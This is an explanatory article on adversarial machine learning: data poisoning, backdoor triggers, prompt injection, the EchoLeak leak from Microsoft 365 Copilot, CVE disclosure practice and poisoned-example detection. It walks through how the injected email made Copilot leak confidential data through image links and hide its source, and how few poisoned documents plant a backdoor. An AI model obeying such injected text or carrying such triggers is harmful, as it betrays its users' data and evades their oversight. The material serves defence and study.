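# Repairing and verifying machine-learning systems against data poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

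## How flaws learned from data differ from bugs in code

In machine learning, part of a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. Spam filters, face recognition systems and chatbots all contain parts made this way. Attackers can target those parts through the data they learn from and the inputs they receive, and the study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The resulting flaws are hard to repair because no programmer wrote them, and anyone who inspects the model for the mistake finds only numbers. Engineers can repair them by changing the data, the model's numbers or the surrounding software, and they verify a repair by gathering evidence that it will withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

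### How training turns examples into weights

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The first layer of an image classifier multiplies the brightness values of a picture's pixels by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Before training, the weights are random, so the classifier's answers are random too.

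Training corrects the weights in small steps. The training program feeds in an example *x* whose correct label is *y*, and a formula called the loss, ℓ, measures how far the model's answer *f*(*x*) was from *y*. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The program then moves all the weights *w* a little way in that direction:

*w* ← *w* − η ∇ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

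Here ∇ℓ is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over all the examples, usually in batches and many times. The rule doesn't check where an example came from, so one supplied by an attacker changes the weights in the same way as a legitimate one.

A language model learns from text by the same rule. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, collected mostly from the internet. They then train it further on example answers that people wrote and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. After that the weights normally stay fixed. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks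 one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An application built on such a model puts the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents into a single sequence for the model to continue. An application that also lets the model's output trigger actions, such as opening a web page or sending email, is called an agent.

### Four threats, and where each one enters

The usual reference for the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the kind of system, by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by whether they happen during training or during deployment, when the finished model processes new inputs.

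Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoned examples can be a small share of the data. In a 2008 demonstration described in the NIST taxonomy, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then blocked more legitimate mail. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's filter, which kept learning from the mail it received.

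A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The attacker plants it during training and sets it off during deployment. The first published case, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some of the training pictures as the trigger and changed those pictures' labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data, but somebody who controls the weights or the training code can also plant one directly, which is a risk for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger.

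An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The attack requires no tampering with training. Researchers have fooled a classifier trained on clean pictures by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

Prompt injection also comes in through the input, as text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email that makes an assistant inside a mail program send similar emails to all the user's contacts once the assistant reads it. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider makes the model act against instructions it should be following, often in ways that harm the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may produce.

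These categories overlap, and so do NIST's. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, point out that NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by both goal and technique, so model poisoning (tampering with the weights) has three identifiers. An incident report is better if it records separately how the attack got in and what it achieved.

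Every claim about an attack or a defence also depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A filter that stops strangers who can only send emails may be useless against a supplier who trained the model. The two extremes of attacker knowledge are white-box and black-box access. White-box access includes a model's weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as well as its outputs, while black-box access only lets a person send inputs and read outputs. Access limits defenders too, since a company that rents a model over the internet usually has only black-box access and so cannot make repairs that require changing the weights.

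### The steps of an ordinary repair

Suppose a booking program crashes whenever a customer enters 29 February. A programmer can reproduce the crash, trace it to a line that gives February 28 days in every year, correct the line, run the test suite and ship a new version, perhaps in an afternoon. Each of these steps works less well for a road-sign classifier that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, or a mail assistant that obeys a stranger's email.

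Reproducing a flaw learned from data is often a matter of chance. The classifier gives the same answer every time to the same image file, but a camera on a moving car never takes the same picture twice, and stickers that work at one distance or in one light may fail in another. A language model can give different results even for identical text, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The basic measure is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. It depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for indirect prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, in coding tasks: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with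 a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have worked about 99% of the time, so some of the test situations probably resisted repeated attempts much better than others. A low success rate on a single attempt also makes a reported attack hard to confirm. If each replay independently has a 4.7% chance of success, someone needs 63 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

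A flaw learned from data has no faulty line of code to find. Conventional vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a missing check on an input, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing AI systems by attacking them. Source code is also meant for people to read. A classifier's answer comes from all its layers together, and no single weight represents "stop sign" in the way that one line of code can set the number of days in February. The cause of a wrong answer may be a handful of training examples collected years earlier, and adversarial examples can work even on a model that nobody has tampered with.

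A model is easy enough to change, but it is hard to limit the change to the flaw. Correcting the line of code about February doesn't affect March, but extra training on pictures of stickered signs changes weights that the classifier also uses for every other sign. Engineers check for this damage by measuring clean accuracy, the model's performance on ordinary inputs with no attack present. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, one of the better defences for classifiers, usually lowers clean accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

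Passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness for a machine-learning model than for code, because nobody has a full specification of what the model should do. A programmer can check a function that returns the number of days in February against the calendar's rules, but no such rules define exactly which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Examples stand in for a definition, and the test set is just more examples. A backdoored model can get all of them right, because ordinary data doesn't contain its trigger. High accuracy on clean data is therefore almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. A low attack success rate is better evidence, but only about the attacks that somebody tried. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can have a very different success rate.

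When the repair is a detector that screens inputs, a third measure is its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Even with a low rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. For example, a mail assistant might receive 10,000 harmless messages a day and ten with injected instructions. A detector that catches all ten and has a false positive rate of 1% raises 110 alarms, of which 100 are false. Staff who get that many false alarms every day will soon switch the detector off or stop checking its alarms.

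Developers build many products on one underlying model, often after further training of their own, and a flaw in that model can spread to all of them. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Conventional security has shared systems for tracking and rating flaws, such as the CVE list, which gives each known flaw a number, and the CVSS severity scale. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted equivalent for AI weaknesses. Vendors also disagree on what counts as a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% addressed AI security explicitly. Where policies covered specific AI flaws, prompt injection was in scope more often (71%) than jailbreaking (27%).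 Piao, Li and Woods consider it an open question whether a model can be "patched" at all.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older flaw that programmers do know how to fix. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written online shop might look up a customer by inserting whatever the visitor typed into a command, between quotation marks that show where the name starts and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database then reads the rest of the entry as part of the command.

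A parameterised query prevents the database from running a visitor's text as a command. The shop's program first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses it, which fixes its structure as a search for one customer whose name equals some value. The program then supplies the visitor's text as that value. Even if the text contains quotation marks or whole commands, the database only searches for a customer with that name. The protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also covers entries that no tester thought of. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that "detection lost and structure won", and find the same pattern in the fixes for related flaws, such as hostile scripts in web pages.

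A language model has no such parser. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of templates for assembling prompts, describes the result as one flat stream of tokens in which the model must infer which parts carry authority. Developers mark the parts with labels such as "system" and "user" or with tags around a document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Both the markings and the attacker's words influence the model's prediction of the next token.

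Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The observer's smallest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A TV of 0.9 would leave an error of 5%. At the first step overlap is certain, because the word "send" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where each representation also reflects position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, and a well-trained model might make it very small. The result also exempts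 designs that process the two kinds of text separately or leave the authorisation of actions to outside software. It is best read as a reason to expect no guarantee from the model alone. It gives no estimate of how often a given model will fail.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix. A database treats commands and stored values as different things, but inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

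He proposed treating the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can induce to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argued that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible aim is to lower the chance of a successful attack and the harm it can do. If the model reads emails from strangers, it should have only tools that one would give a stranger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He recalled that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had spread faster than precautions against it, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

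This argument is about how models work, and its conclusion is tentative: prompt injection "may never" be fully preventable. Training can make a model much less likely to obey text in a document, so its behaviour can partly distinguish instructions from data. But the model learns this distinction, which is therefore as uncertain as any other learned behaviour, whereas code enforces the distinction in a database.

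### The parts that can still be patched

Parts of the system can still be patched. In his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that every machine-learning system is a hybrid with traditional software, and predicted that most attacks would target the traditional part. For example, researchers had made a plastic turtle that a classifier mistook for a gun, but an intruder could get the same effect with far less effort by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun" in a file. Schneier's observation about hybrids still holds, but his prediction predates applications that let a language model read email from strangers. It fits them less well, because an attacker only needs to write a message.

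Changing ordinary settings outside the model can limit the damage from some prompt injections. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines chatbots that turn a user's request into an SQL command and run it. Parameterised queries are little help, because the model writes the command itself. But in the paper's set-up, the chatbot's database account is allowed to read every table and run any kind of statement. An administrator can restrict those permissions in minutes and test that the restrictions work.

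Conventional security also has flaws that cannot be fixed. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks of the internet and is too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making new ones harder, and adding further layers of protection. Both fields therefore have patchable and unpatchable flaws, and a single incident in a machine-learning system often involves both kinds. For example, if a classifier starts identifying turtles as guns, an engineer should check the label file before changing the weights.

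## Confirming a reported failure and deciding who can fix it

Suppose an employee reports that the company's mail assistant ended its summary of the morning's messages with a link to a website nobody there had heard of. The cause might be an email with hidden instructions, a backdoor, poisoned training data, an ordinary weakness of the model or a bug in the program around it. These causes need different repairs, often by different people, so the investigator needs at least a probable cause before asking anyone for a repair.

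### From one report to a probable cause

The investigator should first save the retrieved messages, the developer's instructions, any stored memory, and the model's version and settings, because mailboxes and models change and a later replay may otherwise test something different. Reports often arrive without these details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most had no fixed field for anything beyond the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location and the access channel, since people may reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

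The next step is to replay the request many times in an isolated copy of the system, with a dummy mailbox so that nothing real can leak. Suppose an unwanted link appears in 30 of 100 replays. That rate means little without a baseline, because the assistant may also copy links from harmless newsletters. The investigator therefore runs the same request on another morning's messages, and 12 of 100 replays produce an unwanted link. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, compare two error rates with a standard formula:

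*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of trials, and *q* is the rate in both groups combined. In the example, *z* is 3.1. If the two mornings had the same underlying rate, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. The formula needs at least five failures and five successes in each group, so rarer failures require more replays or an exact test.

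The investigator now removes parts of the input one at a time, first whole messages, then paragraphs and phrases, and measures the failure rate again after each removal. Some tools can locate a trigger in a reported prompt automatically. If the failure depends on a sentence telling the assistant to add a link, prompt injection is the likely cause. If it depends on a word unrelated to the request, a backdoor becomes plausible. Reese and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had poisoned for a competition. The model refused to help with robbing a bank, but agreed when the question ended with the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata".

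Removing a suspected cause from the input can give a misleading result. If either of two emails is enough to cause the failure, deleting only one won't stop it. Deleting text also changes the input's length and context, so it helps to replace the text with something neutral. In one TrojAI experiment, the researchers tested a "false" trigger, a word with no planted meaning, alongside the real one.

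Running the same input on an earlier version of the model, or on a copy known to be clean, shows whether later training introduced the failure. Finally, the investigator checks everything around the model by emptying the stored memory, withholding the retrieved documents, and then sending the saved text straight to the model without the application. The table lists what the results suggest.

| Result | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
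|---|---|---|
| Removing one document or stored memory brings the rate down to the baseline | Injected text | The document happens to contain a trigger, or merely confuses the model |
| One odd word or pattern causes the failure in many unrelated inputs, and a clean model ignores it | Backdoor | A shortcut learned from untampered data |
| A whole topic or class fails without any trigger, and an earlier model handles it well | Poisoned training data | Honest labelling mistakes, or a side effect of other changes in training |
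| Several separately developed models fail on the same input | Ordinary weakness | The developers used the same poisoned data |
| The model behaves well when it receives the saved text directly | Software fault | Different settings, or too few replays |

Deliberate poisoning and an accidental flaw in the data can look identical from outside. Telling them apart usually requires tracing the failure to particular training examples, which only someone with access to the training data can do.

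### Shortcuts that act like planted triggers

A model can respond to a pattern as if someone had planted a trigger even though nobody tampered with its training. Training strengthens any feature that predicts the right label, including accidental ones, so a classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans, or "natural vulnerabilities" where they want to avoid implying intent. They also describe how an opponent could exploit one. If a classifier of aerial pictures has learned that schools tend to have playing fields, an army can build a soccer field on a base so that the classifier labels the base a school.

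TrojAI's evaluators found the problem through false alarms from several teams' detectors, which estimate whether a trained model contains a backdoor. The evaluators picked out the clean models that at most half of the teams had classified correctly. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the programme's first twelve rounds (36 of 252 in the fifth round, for example), and there were only one or two in the other three. They had often undergone stronger adversarial training, and half of those in the fifth round were trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and a false alarm may reflect a weak detector more than a real shortcut in the model.

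A more direct experiment used clean and poisoned classifiers of traffic signs, the poisoned ones having planted triggers. For each classifier, a program adjusted the contents of a patch to make the classifier mislabel pictures as often as possible. The researchers tried three sizes of patch, on the sign and in the background, and ran every attack five times from different random starting points. Large patches usually fooled clean and poisoned models alike. Small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of it, most closely matched the planted triggers. Some of these succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on poisoned models, but in many of those cases the program had rediscovered the planted trigger. Where the attacked class of sign had a trigger, 73% of these highly successful patches led to the same wrong label as the trigger. Excluding the rediscoveries, clean and poisoned models were about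 equally vulnerable, and no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise almost always succeeded in less than 10% of attempts, so the pattern mattered as well as the presence of a patch.

In a classifier, a small pattern that causes the failure nearly every time is evidence of a planted trigger. A success rate of 50% is only weak evidence that no trigger was planted, because an attacker may settle for an unreliable one.

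The researchers also looked for shortcuts in a classifier trained on more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. For each kind, they split the images by one incidental attribute at a time, such as cloud cover, month or hour of the day, and compared the two groups' error rates using the formula above. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest with an absolute *z* of 14.3. A difference that extreme is unlikely to be chance, but *z* grows with the number of images and is a poor measure of how large the gap in errors is. The researchers also tried many time windows and kept the one with the highest score, which inflates the result. They assumed that the attributes vary independently, but if most of the early-morning images came from a few regions, the hour may have nothing to do with the errors. The researchers call the analysis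 exploratory.

There is less evidence on language models. Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan in these models as harmful behaviour set off by a pattern the model learned from untampered text, but they found very little earlier work on it, and their own experiments used only planted triggers. In one experiment, they compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned copies whose triggers were the words "thick" and "seriously". Each poisoned copy gave more attention (a measure of how strongly one token influences the processing of another) to its own trigger than the other two models did. An investigator with white-box access and a clean copy could use the same comparison to support a suspicion about a trigger. However, the experiment used only five prompts per trigger, and because it included no natural trojan, it cannot show whether the comparison would reveal if somebody planted the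 pattern. An exploitable shortcut needs repair either way, so intent matters mainly for deciding whether to keep trusting the supplier.

### Who can act, and who needs to know

A data supplier can withdraw or correct bad examples, but that doesn't change models already trained on them. The model's developer can retrain it or adjust its weights. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, can switch to another version, correct its own code, or restrict what the model reads and does. Users can usually only disconnect a mailbox, delete stored memories or stop using the product. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which gives a vendor's view, describes malicious code that runs when a program opens a model file. The weakness is in the file format and the loading software, so converting the file to a safer format removes the risk without changing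 the weights.

Whoever finds a flaw customarily reports it privately to the vendor and waits for a patch. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues in *Securing AI: How Traditional Vulnerability Disclosure Must Adapt* that this is not enough for machine learning. Patches often fix only part of the flaw, and they can be expensive or make the model worse, so a vendor may decide against one. Users are then like someone still running Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it. They have to protect themselves, which they can do only if someone tells them about the flaw.

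CSET also asks researchers to supply working demonstrations. The owner of ordinary software can often tell from the version number whether a flaw is present. A machine-learning system may have adapted to its user's data, so a flaw in one copy may be missing from another, and the practical way to check is to try the attack. A demonstration also shows whether the attack works under real conditions, such as changing light, noisy data or a second sensor. However, publishing an exploit can help attackers, especially when no complete fix exists. Researchers can reduce that risk by telling the vendor privately first and publishing once users have some protection, but this leaves users uninformed in the meantime.

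The person reporting a failure often has trouble finding anyone responsible. Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, even when the same attack works on several companies' models, so the reporter has to fill in a separate form for each company, with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Whether a vendor accepts a report also depends on the suspected cause. Piao and colleagues found that over 80% of the policies that mentioned data poisoning accepted reports of it. Policies treated harmful output and hallucination inconsistently, even though harmful output may be the only sign of poisoning that a user can see.

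### EchoLeak, from report to fix

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, makes it harder to accept CSET's earlier judgment that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow its instructions to put confidential details in the web address of an image. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

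Three protections failed. Microsoft's injection detector let the email through because its instructions seemed to address a human reader. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed an alternative way of writing them. A rule restricting which sites images could load from allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The email told Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer pointed to the email, and an investigator would have needed a record of the text that Copilot retrieved. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the data left from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the user's browser and company monitoring might therefore hold no trace of the leak.

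Aim Security, the firm that discovered EchoLeak, sent Microsoft a working demonstration in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, and new problems surfaced in May. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the fix was ready in April but was delayed because engineers found more flaws in May. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft fully repaired the flaw on its servers in May. Aim did not disclose the flaw publicly until 11 June, when Microsoft published an advisory for it, numbered CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said the five months were on the "very high side of something like this".

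Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips that style of link, and embedded images, from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. These changes to the surrounding software block this particular route for getting data out, but they do not change the model itself.

### How the CVE list treats model flaws

Organisations called numbering authorities, often the vendors themselves, decide which flaws go on the CVE list. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, forbid them to base that decision solely on a product's use of machine learning. A flaw can get a number before it has a fix, so flaws that nobody can fully repair can still be listed. Authorities may choose to give a number to a product that somebody has altered to contain a backdoor. A way around an inherently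 imperfect detector should not normally get one, unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. A new wording that gets past an injection detector would therefore get no number by itself, though the data leak it leads to could.

In practice, the CVE system favours flaws in applications. The CVE Board's AI working group told a board meeting in October 2025 that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). NVIDIA takes the same position, arguing that all models are susceptible to adversarial examples and that a CVE number for one model would not help anyone fix the problem. It allows one possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because those are a specific file that people can identify and avoid.

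Vendors differ in when they assign CVE numbers. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak although it fixed the flaw on its own servers. OpenAI (2025) generally does not number server-side flaws and excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, so it would usually not number a flaw like ShadowLeak. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it or does not answer within 72 hours, another body decides under the CVE rules.

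Records of AI vulnerabilities are sparse. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 0.52% concerned attacks on AI itself, and another 1.05% were conventional flaws in AI software and its suppliers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found only 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023.

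Classification is also unsettled. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, part of a companion list of the types of mistake that cause such flaws, acknowledged in April 2026 that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the underlying weaknesses. Severity scores vary too. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. Such second opinions may become rarer. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the database's staff stopped trying to analyse every entry in full.

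### Copies that a fix may not reach

Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once because it runs on Microsoft's servers. The developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Every owner of a copy has to hear about the flaw, replace the file and test their product again. Owners who have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, usually have to repeat that training on the new version, and may no longer have the data or the money to do so.

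Owners of fine-tuned copies may not know whether their copies have the flaw. Further training can weaken a backdoor or leave it intact, and CSET warns that slight differences between copies make it harder to verify the base model and anything built from it. CVE records identify products by details such as name and version, which a renamed, fine-tuned copy may not share. CVE rules give products a single number if they share the vulnerable code, but it is unclear whether altered weights count as shared code.

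Even in conventional software, inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to tell which products contain a flawed component, as Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026). Olandt suggested recording each component's original source in a machine-readable inventory. Owners of a fine-tuned model could likewise record the name and exact version of its base model. When a report about the base model appears, they could then run the report's demonstration on their own copy.

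## Finding poisoned examples in training data

When investigators suspect that training data was poisoned, they have to find the bad examples among what may be billions of good ones. Deleting them protects only models trained afterwards. The fewer examples an attacker needs, the more thorough the search must be.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. That made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, and the two smallest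 sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with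 harmful requests after a trigger. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a narrow behaviour, partly because it can be measured before a model has learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but extra training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with backdoored models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, which they turned into command-line agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's program on the user's machine. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest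 model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

These backdoors survived, but the dose was much larger, at 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion) compared with about 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also report some success at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's dose. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the study cannot show whether the amount of poisoned text or its share of the training data matters.

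In other studies, model size or the poisoned share of the data did matter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights and under 15% in one with 709 million. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study of poison disguised as clean data, found that the share mattered, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general damage to quality grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The figure of 250 therefore shows that a tiny share can be enough for a simple backdoor, but it is not a safe limit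 for other behaviours.

### Recording where data came from

Prevention starts with recording where each example came from, when it was collected, who supplied it and how it was processed. Developers can detect later changes with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing even one pixel or letter gives a different fingerprint. A publisher can also sign the list of hashes with a secret key, which lets users check who released the list and that nobody has altered it. Developers can then train on a fixed snapshot, a stored copy of the data, instead of downloading the data again each time.

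*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of what happens without these precautions. Some large image collections were lists of web addresses from which each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses had expired, so anybody could buy them and serve different pictures to later users. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning image data, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Wikipedia's editors soon undo most vandalism, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it. According to Souly, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

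Hashes computed when the collection was made would expose the swapped pictures. Strict checking would also reject harmless pictures that a website had only resized or recompressed. Hashes don't help with Wikipedia if the vandalism was there when the snapshot was made, because the hash then matches the poisoned page. Signatures have the same limit, since a signature identifies the publisher but does not show whether the content is clean.

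Since then, attention has moved from a few well-known sources to the open web. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Graf and colleagues instead estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would reach such a set. They examined 181,857 pages from a web crawl, found comments on 3.4% of them, and replaced those comments with test text in their own copies. The text survived conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for language, quality and the like. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a comment on a random page ends up in the training data:

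0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, so moderation and login requirements would lower the success rate. Advertisements did not work for planting text because the crawler does not save their text. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

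A poisoned comment can appear on a reputable page, so developers cannot find it from source records alone. Once someone has confirmed one poisoned comment, developers can use the records to search for the same text elsewhere, examine other pages from the same period and list the models trained on those pages.

### Looking for outliers in a model's activations

Without such a lead, a defender can look for examples that affect a model in an unusual way. Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018, does this for classifiers. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then runs all the examples with one label through it and saves the activations of a late layer. This gives a list of numbers *h*ᵢ for each example. After subtracting the average list μ, the defender finds the direction *v* along which the examples vary most, and scores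 each one by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

*s*ᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − μ) · *v*)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, and trains a new model on the rest. The method works if the backdoored model responds strongly to the trigger, because that response shifts the poisoned examples away from the others in a shared direction.

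That direction stands out when the poison makes its variance larger than the variance in any other direction. If a share ε of the examples lies at a distance Δ from the rest, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 in that direction and as much as 4 in another. The poison must then add more than 3, which requires a distance of about 8 if 5% of the examples are poisoned, but about 3,500 if 250 documents in a billion are. Spectral signatures therefore suit a classifier with a few per cent of poison in one class much better than a web-scale text collection, which has no classes to search one at a time.

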